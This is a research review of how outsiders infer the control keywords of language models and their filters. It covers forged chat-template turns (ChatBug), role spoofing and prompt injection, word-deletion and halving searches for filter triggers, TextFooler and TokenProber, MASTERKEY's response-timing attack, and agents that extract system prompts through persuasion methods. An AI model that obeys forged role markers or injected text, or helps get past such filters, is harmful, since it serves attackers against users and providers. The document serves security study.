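# How attackers infer control keywords from a language model's outputs, and how well defences work

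## What are control keywords, and why do language models obey them?

A control keyword is a word, string or token that changes how a language model, or the filter around it, behaves in ways the keyword's ordinary meaning doesn't explain. Some are plain words on a provider's blocklist. Others are markers that separate speakers in the text a model reads and that users never see. Control keywords matter for security because an outsider who can only send text and read replies can often work them out, and then use them to get forbidden answers or plant instructions.

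*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case. A user writes a request that the model would normally refuse, then adds a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the first few words of a willing answer. The model carries on from those words as though it had already agreed. When 520 requests were sent alone to Llama-3, then a new model, a classifier found no harmful answers. With the forged opening added, it found harmful answers to 84.2% of them.

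### How a conversation becomes one sequence

The trick depends on how chat software passes a conversation to the model. A program called the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the model each token's number. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Tell me a story", which becomes four tokens. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that means "stop".

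A base model is trained on a huge body of text and will continue any text plausibly. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations in a fixed format, called the chat template. Most templates use special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that developers reserve for structure and that should not occur in ordinary text. In the Qwen family of models, for example, some special tokens open and close a turn, and others enclose a tool call, the tool's result or the model's reasoning (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*). The role marker is the part of the template that shows who is speaking. It can be a special token or an ordinary word, such as "user", directly after one.

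Jiang and colleagues write a prompt with a single question as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins pieces end to end, b opens a turn, r₁ names the user, m is the user's message, e closes the turn and r₂ names the assistant. Only m should come from the user. Because the sequence breaks off just after r₂, the likeliest continuation is an answer. In the attack on Llama-3 the sequence had one more piece at the end, a few words from the attacker in the place where the model's own words belong.

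Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, shows how a template combines messages into a single string. In its example, a developer supplies one message telling the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate and another asking how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template produces a string with these parts in order: a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction, an end marker, a marker for the user role, the helicopter question, an end marker, and a marker for the assistant role. The model then continues the string with pirate talk about helicopters being flying machines. According to the guide, without the last marker a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Even models built from the same base can use different markers, and each would perform far worse with the wrong set.

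The pirate instruction is a very short system prompt. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that system prompts may be relevant to security and that attackers try to extract them. In the flattened sequence, a system prompt is the text that comes first and has no separate channel.

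### Why nothing enforces the boundaries

Models learn to obey the markers in the second round of training. In the training conversations, a request always followed the user's marker and an answer always followed the assistant's, so the model learned to predict the same pattern. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and developers stopped them with queries that keep the user's input in a separate slot, where the database can never run it as a command. A language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token from everything before it, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

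Chat software can ensure that only the template produces special tokens. If a user or a web page supplies the same characters, the tokeniser splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the real boundaries remain distinguishable from typed ones. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model could then identify the speaker by finding the most recent special token and reading the role named right after it. A transformer (the standard design of language models) could do this with only two layers, yet typed imitations of special tokens still fool leading models.

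Their explanation is that training doesn't distinguish the correct rule for identifying the speaker from shortcuts that usually work. In ordinary conversations, users write short instructions and tools return blocks of structured data, so a model that guesses the speaker from style is right in nearly every case. A model that looks for anything resembling a role marker does just as well. These shortcuts fail only on text written to mislead, which is rare in ordinary training data.

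Researchers disagree about which shortcut does the most harm. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, blame style. They wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained small classifiers to identify the role from a model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct markers, passages of the model's reasoning received an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text.

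That result comes from one conversation with one model, and a classifier's reading does not prove that the model acts on what the classifier detects. A second experiment, by Ye and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. They planted forged reasoning in prompts, then had another model reword it to keep the argument but remove phrasing typical of the target model. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

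Edelman and colleagues got more mixed results when they asked models directly whether a given snippet came from a tool. Some of the test conversations had misleading content under genuine markers. Others had fake markers around random web text, so that style gave no clue. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers also trained a two-layer toy model. After ordinary chat training, it judged by content and resisted fake markers. After further training against misleading content, it resisted misleading content but was fooled by fake markers. Similarly, training a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, against misleading content gave it no protection from fakes of its own template's markers.

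Style matters a great deal, but the claim that it generally matters more than markers is too strong. Training a model against one kind of deception can lead it to rely on another shortcut instead.

### Four kinds of control keyword

Role markers are the most studied kind of control keyword, but other strings also have larger effects than their meaning would suggest, and some of these never reach the model.

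| Kind | Who sets it | Where it acts | What an attacker wants from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role markers | The model's developer, in training | In the model | To pass off text as the user's, the provider's or the model's own |
| Separators and safety reminders | The application's developer, in the prompt | In the model | To end a data section early, or to word a request around the reminder |
| Words that trip a filter | The provider or the application's developer | In a filter before or after the model | To avoid them, or to plant them and cut off someone else's session |
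| Reserved strings with a fixed effect | The provider | In the provider's service | To set off the effect inside someone else's application |

Developers of open-weight models publish their templates, and therefore their role markers, along with the weights. Companies with proprietary models generally do not, and Zhu and colleagues concede that their method of inserting special tokens directly does not work on chatbots that run on proprietary models. Deng and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker does not know the template and has to search for something that works.

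A separator is a string that an application developer puts around untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, to mark it as data. David C lists separators among the measures that make injection harder, and mentions labelled tags like those common in web code. A safety reminder is a sentence in the prompt that restates a rule, such as to ignore any instructions inside a document. A particular developer's separator may never have appeared in the model's training data, so it gets its meaning from the instructions that explain it. If the untrusted text contains a copy of the closing separator, the model has little information for telling which one is real.

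Filter words work differently, because ordinary software can enforce them. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one such filter on Amazon's cloud platform. A developer can list up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, and the service looks for exact matches in prompts and replies. Other services filter with a second language model, such as Llama Guard 3, which rates whole prompts and replies as safe or unsafe and has no word list that an attacker could recover.

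Attackers can also use filter words against ordinary users. In late 2024, people discovered that a few personal names made ChatGPT end the conversation in any context. One belonged to an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements about him. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the same names worked normally through OpenAI's developer interface, which is good evidence that the block was outside the model. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image containing one of the names in faint lettering could stop a session, and the user might never find out why.

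The best-documented reserved string was a test string that Anthropic published in 2025 in *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers. The string made the service refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explained that anyone who could get the string into a support ticket, a stored document or a tool's output could halt an application that ran on Claude. If the application saved the conversation and resent it with each new message, the refusals continued until somebody removed the string. The refusal also revealed to outsiders which company's model the application used. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and its developer page no longer lists it. According to the current page, a refusal can come from Anthropic's classifiers, from a check on the input or from the model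 itself.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attackers use control keywords for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which people often confuse, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something that its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads for someone else. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter may never see the line.

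Some sources define prompt injection more broadly. NIST includes "direct" prompt injection, in which a user's own message overrides the developer's instructions, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a more trusted role. The narrower usage is more practical because it distinguishes attacks by whom they harm. The same marker can be used in both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A user can forge an assistant turn to help get a forbidden answer, and an attacker can forge a user turn on a web page to make somebody else's AI agent carry out the attacker's instructions.

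### What the attacker sees, and what a success rate means

A black-box attacker can send inputs and observe replies but cannot see the model's weights, its gradients (which show how a small change to the input would shift the output) or any hidden prompts. Black-box attackers still differ in what they know. The attacker in Deng and colleagues' study does not know the chat template. Zhu and colleagues' attacker also works through an online service, but the model is open-weight, so the template is public and the attacker can study a copy of the model. NIST would put that case between black-box and white-box. Some services also return the probabilities of individual tokens with each reply.

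Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful under the study's own test. Jiang and colleagues divide the number of harmful responses by the number of queries, and they used two judges to decide which responses were harmful. The first counted every reply that contained no stock phrase of refusal. The second was Llama-Guard-2, a model that classifies replies as harmful or not. When they removed all special tokens from the template of Vicuna, an open model of the time, the success rate was 90.6% under the first judge and 40.4% under the second. A rambling, useless reply counts as harmful under the first judge but may not under the second. Readers can't simply correct for the difference, because the first judge does not always give the higher rate. In one test of Google's Gemini, the rate was 70.2% with phrase matching and 83.5% with the classifier.

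*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and ran eight evaluators on the same outputs. The choice of evaluator changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two open-weight models and two attacks, but a reversal on the same outputs is enough to cast doubt on rankings across studies.

Attack success rates depend on the test prompts and the rule for combining attempts, as well as on the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a well-known result in which jailbreaks about political activities had the highest success rate of any category, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many of those test prompts were not really harmful, so a model that answered them had not necessarily failed. An attack that works 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent tries about 92% of the time, and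 a paper could report either number as the success rate.

A raw attack success rate can mislead, even when a study tests every model with the same attack and tasks, because some models are more reluctant to carry out the requests even when the real user makes them. Edelman and colleagues hid malicious requests behind fake user markers in a tool's output, and also had the user make the same requests openly. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the hidden requests and agreed to 28.6% of the open ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 carried out 43.2% and agreed to 65.5%. Opus 5 therefore had the lower attack success rate, although it followed the forged user about as often as the real one and Sonnet 5 followed the forged user less often.

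## How can an outsider tell which words matter?

Someone who suspects that a particular word triggered a refusal can remove the word, resend the prompt and see whether the reply changes. Most methods for finding control keywords from outside build on this test. Such probing is slower than getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, but it also works on filters, which have no instructions to reveal.

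### Deleting and halving

If a deterministic filter blocks any message containing one particular word, a tester can find that word in a blocked 64-word message by removing each word in turn. Of the 64 shortened messages, only the one without the trigger word gets through.

Halving is much faster than deletion. The tester sends only the first 32 of the 64 words. If the filter blocks them, the trigger is among them, and otherwise it is in the other 32. Each message halves the number of candidates, so six messages reduce 64 words to one. For a 1,024-word message, deletion would take 1,024 messages and halving would take ten.

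Both counts assume a single trigger. If a message contains two words that would each set off the filter, deleting one word at a time finds neither, because the other is still there. Halving still works because at least one half always contains a trigger, so the tester can find one, remove it and start again.

The weaknesses are reversed when the filter blocks a message only if it contains two particular words. Deletion works because removing either word lets the message through, although the tester may wrongly conclude that each word is a trigger by itself. Halving fails as soon as the two words fall into different halves, because the filter lets both halves through. If the words are at random positions in a 64-word message, the first cut separates them 51% of the time, and if it doesn't, a later cut will.

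Such combinations are common on Chinese platforms. Techdirt's *China's Precision Censorship Machine Allows Some Controversial Keywords* (2017) gives an example from WeChat, China's largest messaging service. Users could send the Chinese phrases for "Mainland China", "Wang Quanzhang's Wife" and "Harassment on Relatives" separately, but WeChat censored a message containing all three.

A tester can adapt halving to this kind of filter. The tester uses halving to find the shortest opening stretch of the message that the filter blocks. The last word of that stretch must belong to the combination, because the filter allows the stretch without it. The tester then keeps that word in every message and searches the earlier words the same way. Finding each word in the combination takes about six messages, so finding a pair hidden among 64 words takes about a dozen, plus one to check that the filter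 blocks the pair alone.

Using fewer messages matters when they are hard to send. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, used to find the keyword combinations WeChat censors by sending whole news articles and then cutting down the ones that were blocked. This became less practical when WeChat made accounts harder to register. *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (Xiong and Knockel, 2019) presents an algorithm that borrows ideas from group testing, the branch of statistics that deals with testing many samples at once. It needed on average 10.3% as many messages as the old algorithm. A summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, gives averages of about 35 messages per article for the new algorithm and 343 for the old one. According to the summary, the new algorithm was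 also the only one the researchers tried that gave correct results when an article contained several combinations or when combinations shared words.

### When the same prompt gets different replies

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. One changed reply then proves little, and the tester has to compare refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, and refuses it 60% of the time once a certain word is gone. A standard formula gives the number of queries that the tester needs for each version:

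n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.33 / 0.09, or about 29 queries per version. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 90% versus 80%, takes far more queries, about 196 per version.

To test all 64 words, the tester would send the full prompt and each of the 64 shortened prompts 29 times, for a total of 1,885 queries. Even then, a 5% risk of error on each of the 63 harmless words would produce about three false alarms. Keeping the risk of any false alarm in the whole test at 5% would require a stricter threshold, and with it about 65 queries per version, or more than 4,200 in total.

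Halving a request saves less here than it does with a simple filter. A filter that matches strings works the same way on half a sentence, but a model may answer half a request simply because the harmful part is gone. Deleting a word can cause a milder version of the same problem. If a tester removes the name of the poison from a question about poisoning someone, the model may answer because what remains is no longer dangerous. The word mattered only for its ordinary meaning, so it isn't a control keyword.

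Deleting words finds candidates, but the tester needs another comparison to identify which of them are control keywords. The tester can replace a candidate with a synonym, which changes the string but keeps the meaning, or put the same word into a harmless sentence to change the meaning.

### Ranking words by importance

A tester learns more from each query when a system reports its confidence. If removing a word lowers a filter's confidence that a message is harmful from 97% to 71%, the tester has measured the word's effect, even though the filter still blocks the message.

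Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built an attack called TextFooler on this principle. Its targets were text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. The attacker could not see inside them but did receive a confidence score with every verdict. TextFooler deletes each word w from a text X in turn and calculates its importance as

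I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

where F is the classifier's confidence in its original verdict. If the deletion changes the verdict, TextFooler also adds the increase in confidence in the new verdict, which moves the word up the ranking. It then works down from the top, replacing words with close synonyms of the same part of speech until the verdict changes.

One experiment tested whether ranking the words made the attack more effective. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, classified 86.0% of film reviews correctly before the attack. Its accuracy fell to 11.5% after TextFooler replaced about one word in six, but only to 68.3% when the researchers chose the same share of words at random. On news stories, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% with ranking and to 80.8% without it. BERT's decisions therefore depended mostly on a few words, which an outsider could find.

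The attack took an average of 166 queries per film review of about 20 words and 4,403 per news article of about 885 words. Ranking took only a small part of these, at one query per word, and most of the rest went on trying synonyms.

Because TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, it also tests whether classifiers respond to meaning or to particular words. In a check on 100 altered film reviews, human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time, although the classifier had labelled them differently. The classifiers were evidently reacting to particular words in ways that the words' meaning did not justify. They were also reacting to different words. When the researchers gave altered reviews that had fooled one classifier to two others, those two still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. An attacker's word ranking from a substitute model may therefore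 be of little use against the real target.

These classifiers are now obsolete, but later attacks on generative models rank words in much the same way. Someone attacking a classifier only has to change its output, whereas someone attacking the filter around an image generator also wants the forbidden image. If the attacker removes every word that the filter blocks, the resulting image may be harmless.

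Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *TokenProber*, dealt with this by scoring each word against two filters. One was the target. The other was a substitute that the researchers had trained on machine-generated images, to stand in for a judgement of what the image really showed. For each word w in a prompt P, they calculated

D(w) = R(P without w) − T(P without w)

where T is the target filter's estimate of the probability that the result is unsafe, and R is the substitute's. A high score means that without the word, the target filter is fairly satisfied but the image still looks unsafe to the substitute. Such a word affects the filter more than it affects the picture, which is close to the definition of a control keyword. TokenProber handles openly explicit words separately, with a ready-made list, because the picture depends on them.

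Scoring takes two queries per word, so the researchers did it only once for each prompt. The program then spent up to 60 rounds altering words. The tests covered more than 320 prompts, five filters and three image generators, including two old versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers checked the images by eye and found that TokenProber got an unsafe image past the filter about 70% of the time. An earlier attack, SneakyPrompt, succeeded about 25% of the time, even when they gave it TokenProber's test for success. Its successes took an average of 47.5 queries, compared with 25.5 for TokenProber. TextFooler averaged no more than 10%, because it was built to fool the filter and does nothing to preserve the image.

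TokenProber needs a probability from the target filter. The researchers could read it directly because the filters they tested were open-source. A commercial service that replies only with a refusal reveals much less, so an attacker who wanted the same ranking would have to estimate it from repeated queries or measure something else.

### Timing a hidden filter

In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tried 85 known jailbreak prompts on four chatbots, with 20 forbidden questions and ten attempts at each combination. The prompts worked 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 7.13% on GPT-4, but only 0.40% on Google's Bard and 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Refusals from the OpenAI chatbots also named the policy that a request had broken, whereas those from Bard and Bing Chat gave no reason. The researchers suspected that these two services had an additional filter, and measured response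 times to study it without an explanation from the service.

The idea comes from an old attack on databases. Some websites pass a visitor's input to a database but never show the result. An attacker can still extract information by adding a command to the input that makes the database wait five seconds if a guess is true, for example that the first character of its version number is 5. If the page loads slowly, the guess was right. With enough guesses, the attacker can read out everything in the database.

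Chatbots have no such command, but they produce answers one token at a time, so longer answers take more time. The researchers confirmed this by asking all four chatbots for answers of set lengths. The average time rose from 6.8 seconds for 50 tokens to 15.2 seconds for 200. The correlation between length and time was 0.84 for GPT-4 but only 0.47 for Bing Chat. If a filter interrupts an answer, the time until the refusal should therefore show roughly how much the model had written.

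For the baseline, the researchers put two harmless questions into one prompt and specified the length of each answer. They then compared the baseline with three controls:

- In Control 1, a forbidden question followed a harmless one. A filter that read the prompt would refuse at once.
- In Control 2, the forbidden question came first. A filter that watched the answer as it appeared would stop it early, but a filter that waited for the complete answer would take as long as the baseline.
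- In Control 3, the prompt told the model to put a forbidden word at a set position in an otherwise harmless answer. A filter that matched words would stop the answer at about that position.

The table gives the average times in seconds. The z-score measures the difference from the baseline relative to random variation, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the 5% level.

| Service and length in tokens | Baseline | Control 1 | Control 2 | Control 3 | Control 3 z-score | Control 3 p-value |
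|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 50 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 | −2.11 | 0.03 |
| Bard, 100 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.02 | < 0.01 |
| Bard, 150 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Bard, 200 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 11.9 | −3.81 | < 0.01 |
| Bing Chat, 50 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 12.6 | −6.85 | < 0.01 |
| Bing Chat, 100 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 15.2 | −4.51 | < 0.01 |
| Bing Chat, 150 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 18.5 | −3.85 | < 0.01 |
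| Bing Chat, 200 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 4.9 | 22.1 | −5.09 | < 0.01 |

Control 1 took about as long as the baseline, with an average z-score of −1.46 and an average p-value of 0.34. The researchers concluded that neither service filtered prompts. Three of the eight comparisons were significant, but in all three the refusal came later than the baseline answer, and a prompt filter should have made it come sooner. The researchers also asked a question on a forbidden subject that the model could answer with just yes or no, and neither service blocked it. They concede that the timing test would not have detected a service that flagged a bad prompt but generated the answer anyway.

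Control 2 gave the clearest result, with an average z-score of 29.48. Bard refused after 1.1 to 1.4 seconds and Bing Chat after 4.4 to 4.9 seconds, however long an answer the prompt had asked for, so something was stopping the answer early. From this result alone, it could have been the model, which might have declined the first question in a few words and gone no further. Control 1 makes a separate filter more likely, because its refusal arrived only after enough time for a full answer.

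The case for keyword matching rests on Control 3 and is much weaker. Seven of the eight rows differ significantly from the baseline, but the researchers concluded that the times did not, because the average z-score was −2.45 and the average p-value was 0.07. They inferred that the filter had probably reacted to the word as soon as it appeared. Averaging p-values is not a valid way to combine tests, and the average here is above 0.05 only because of Bard's result at 150 tokens, where the p-value of 0.56 contributes 0.07 to the average by itself. Averaging the z-scores also hides differences, because Bard's 6.02 cancels out part of the negative scores. Six of the eight rows would remain significant under a threshold strict enough to allow for eight tests.

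Statistical significance isn't really the right test either, because it depends on the number of measurements as well as the size of the difference. The size of the differences supports the researchers' case better. Every Control 3 time is within about 25% of its baseline, and the times rise steadily as the forbidden word moves further into the answer, so the filters did react at roughly the point where the word appeared.

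A filter that judged meaning could have done the same. The researchers assumed that such a filter would need extra time to take in the context, but they didn't measure one. A small classifier that rereads the answer every few tokens might stop it almost as quickly as a word list would. On Bing Chat, the refusals in Control 3 came 1.5 to 2.5 seconds later than the baseline. Under the researchers' assumption, this delay would be slight evidence for a filter that judged meaning, but it could equally be the time the service took to replace the answer with a refusal.

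Timing measurements could have distinguished the two explanations if the prompts had been different. If a service stops an answer at a listed word in an innocent sentence, such as a dictionary definition, it is probably matching words. If it also stops a harmful passage that contains no listed word, it is filtering by meaning as well. Deng, Liu and colleagues concluded that the filters did both, but none of their controls varied meaning and wording separately.

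They used what they had inferred to write a jailbreak prompt that told the model to format its answer so that a word filter would not recognise the forbidden words. It worked on all four chatbots. They then trained an open model, Vicuna 13B, to rewrite jailbreak prompts, rewarding it for versions that succeeded on several chatbots. The rewritten prompts succeeded in 21.58% of queries on average, compared with 7.33% for the originals. They succeeded in 14.51% of queries on Bard and 13.63% on Bing Chat, where the originals had almost always failed.

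It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the timing tests. Slightly more than half of the increase in the average came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose filters the researchers had not timed. The researchers tested their system without parts of the training, but not without the formatting tricks. The results for Bard and Bing Chat are better evidence, because prompts that GPT-4 had rewritten succeeded less than 3% of the time on those chatbots. Even so, the specially trained model differed from GPT-4 in more than the information it had about the filters. Both chatbots have since changed greatly, and the study is now mainly of interest for its method.

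### The names that stopped ChatGPT, and Copilot's word list

The personal names that made ChatGPT end conversations in late 2024 are a much clearer case of string matching. The effect was consistent, so one query was enough to test a name, and the comparisons that the timing study lacked were easy to run.

Reporters mostly wanted to know what the names had in common. Two belonged to law professors whose work the New York Times had cited in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* tested the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit, and ChatGPT handled them normally. Ars Technica tried the name of a man who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and that caused no error either. Probing had revealed which strings were blocked, but neither the lawsuit nor a defamation claim was enough to explain why. OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David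 Mayer", the name that had started the affair, and it removed the block.

Other tests changed the string but kept the meaning. 404 Media reported that asking ChatGPT to read the name from a backwards spelling still ended the chat. But a user wrote in *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that ChatGPT had no trouble understanding the name in an encoded form. These results would both follow if the filter looked for the exact name in the text that ChatGPT was about to show. ChatGPT had to write out the real name to read the backwards spelling, but it could understand the encoded name without writing it. The encoded test is one user's report, but it agrees with Ars Technica's description of a fixed filter on the model's output.

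Deleting words from a blocked message shows which one is responsible, but the tester must first find a blocked message. Here users came across one of the names by accident, and people then guessed others from news stories and court cases. A long and varied list would be far harder to recover this way.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had such a list, with 1,170 blocked words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, recovered it in 2021. He wasn't limited to Copilot's replies, because GitHub had put the list into the software on users' own machines, as hashes. A hash is a number calculated from a word, and it is hard to turn back into the word. But anyone can calculate the hashes of millions of likely words and look for matches. These guesses take very little computation, and GitHub couldn't see or limit them.

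The same search through replies would have been slow. Suppose a tester has a dictionary of 100,000 words and doesn't know which 1,170 of them are on the list. Testing every word separately takes 100,000 queries. Testing them in groups helps, but each reply shows only whether the filter blocked the message, and no method based on such replies could reliably identify the whole list in fewer than about 9,200 queries. A tester with good guesses about what a company would want to block would need fewer. The Copilot case is therefore evidence that hashing a word list doesn't keep it secret once users have a copy, but it is little help in judging how well a list would stay secret on a company's own servers.

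### Do models react to alarming words or to harmful requests?

An attacker can fool a string-matching filter by changing the strings. Whether this also works on a model's own refusals depends on what the model reacts to. A question about making a weapon usually contains alarming words and asks for something harmful, so either could trigger a refusal.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, separated alarming wording from harmfulness with a two-by-two test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The test used four groups of 120 prompts: harmful requests with alarming words; harmful requests without them; harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process; and ordinary harmless requests. Both harmful groups came from the same collection. Kwon fixed the list of alarming words before looking at any results.

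| Prompts | Alarming words | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | 100% |
| Harmful | No | 100% |
| Harmless | Yes | 59% |
| Harmless | No | 8% |

Taking the alarming words out of harmful requests made no difference. Kwon also trained a small classifier to estimate how harmful a request was from the model's internal activations, and it gave the two harmful groups almost identical scores, 0.983 and 0.982. But alarming words apparently mattered a great deal in harmless prompts. The model refused more than half of the alarming-sounding questions, even though the classifier gave them an average score of only 0.225.

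Kwon used a logistic regression to estimate how much each factor raised the odds of a refusal. Harmful content multiplied the odds by about 167 and alarming words by about 9. The regression coefficients, 5.12 and 2.20, are the natural logarithms of these multipliers.

The coefficient of 5.12 for harmful content must partly reflect how the fitting program kept it finite. The model refused every harmful prompt, so the data put no upper limit on the effect, and an ordinary regression would push the coefficient towards infinity. Kwon points out that the two harmless groups came from different collections, so other features of the prompts may explain some of the difference between 59% and 8%. Kwon therefore treats the estimated effect of alarming words as an upper bound.

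The 100% refusal rates also meant the test could not have detected a small effect of alarming words on harmful requests. Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, a model of similar size that refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. It refused only 12% of the harmless questions that sounded alarming. The coefficients were 2.83 for harmful content and 0.55 for alarming words.

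Kwon calls the seven-point difference between the harmful groups small but real, but with 120 prompts in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 750 prompts per group, by the formula used earlier for refusal rates. In both models, harmful requests without alarming words got far more refusals than harmless questions with them, and this larger difference is less likely to be chance.

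Another of Kwon's experiments supports the same conclusion. Kwon forced the model to begin its reply with a few agreeable words, as in the attack on Llama-3 described at the beginning, but weakened the attack so that the model still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. The number of alarming words in a request barely predicted whether the model would refuse it. The classifier's harm score predicted refusals somewhat better, but still only modestly.

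Both models in the two-by-two test are tiny by 2026 standards, and larger ones may behave differently. If the pattern holds, an attacker who finds and removes alarming words will get past a word list much more often than past the model behind it. The model's sensitivity to such words would most affect ordinary users with harmless questions.

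## Will a model repeat its hidden instructions and markers?

An attacker who gets a model to repeat its system prompt can learn many of a service's control keywords at once, including separators, safety rules and tool names, whereas deletion and timing tests reveal them slowly.

### Why hidden text leaks

A model has to read a hidden instruction to follow it, so it can copy that instruction as easily as any other text it has read. Developers often tell the model not to repeat its prompt, but this is only another instruction, and it competes with the user's request. Ordinary software can check a user's permissions before it fetches a confidential record, whereas a language model has already read its hidden instructions by the time a user asks for them.

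Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how often models reveal a secret they have been told to keep. They put a random 16-character code into the system prompt of 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The prompt told each model never to reveal the code, even in forms such as poems or translations. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to extract it. The agent got the code from 296 models, or 86% of the 346 it could test. It began by asking each model to translate its instructions into French, and 116 models included the code in their translation despite the ban.

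Fifty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, never revealed the code. Once only about 50 models had not revealed it, roughly 2,700 more conversations with them produced one more leak. Some of those conversations used forged system turns, which never extracted the complete code. Training can evidently make a model much better at withholding a secret, but newer models are not always better, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code and GPT-5 did not.

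### An agent that learns what to ask

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, went after whole system prompts instead of a planted code. They gave a coding agent 28 methods of persuasion. Half take a single message, such as a claim to be an auditor or a request for the instructions in another format. The other half take several turns, and typically start with something harmless and ask for a little more each time. The list of methods is fixed, and the agent learns which of them work on a particular model. Before each attempt it gives every method s a score:

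UCB(s) = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the method's success rate, n is the number of times the agent has used it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term is a bonus for methods the agent has hardly tried. Suppose that after ten attempts, one method has worked in three of its five tries and another has failed in its only try. The first scores 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56 and the second 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent tries the second method next.

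In January 2026, the researchers ran the agent on 41 models, again through OpenRouter, with up to 20 attempts per model, and reported success on all of them. The agent needed an average of 4.8 turns for the 12 closed models, 2.4 for the 23 open-weight models, and 1.3 for the six community fine-tunes (open models that outsiders have trained further). Asking the model once to reflect on its own guidelines was enough for 33 of the 41.

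### A real prompt or a plausible invention?

Serpa and colleagues could check each leak exactly, because a model has practically no chance of guessing a random 16-character code. Zheng and colleagues had no original for most of their targets, so they checked whether a model's answers agreed with each other. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the researchers compared two lists A and B by their cosine similarity:

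sim(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

The result is close to 1 when two texts have similar content. The researchers calculated it for answers to the same method used twice and for answers to different methods, then averaged the two figures. They counted an average of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction.

The reasoning is that a model that makes up a prompt should make up a different one each time. But a model can also describe habits it learned in training, and that description would be just as stable. In May 2025, Simon Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through Anthropic's developer interface which model it was, and it answered that it was built to be helpful, harmless and honest (*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*). Zheng and colleagues found the same three principles in about nine out of ten extracted prompts and took this as a sign that the industry writes similar prompts, but similar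 training would produce the same result.

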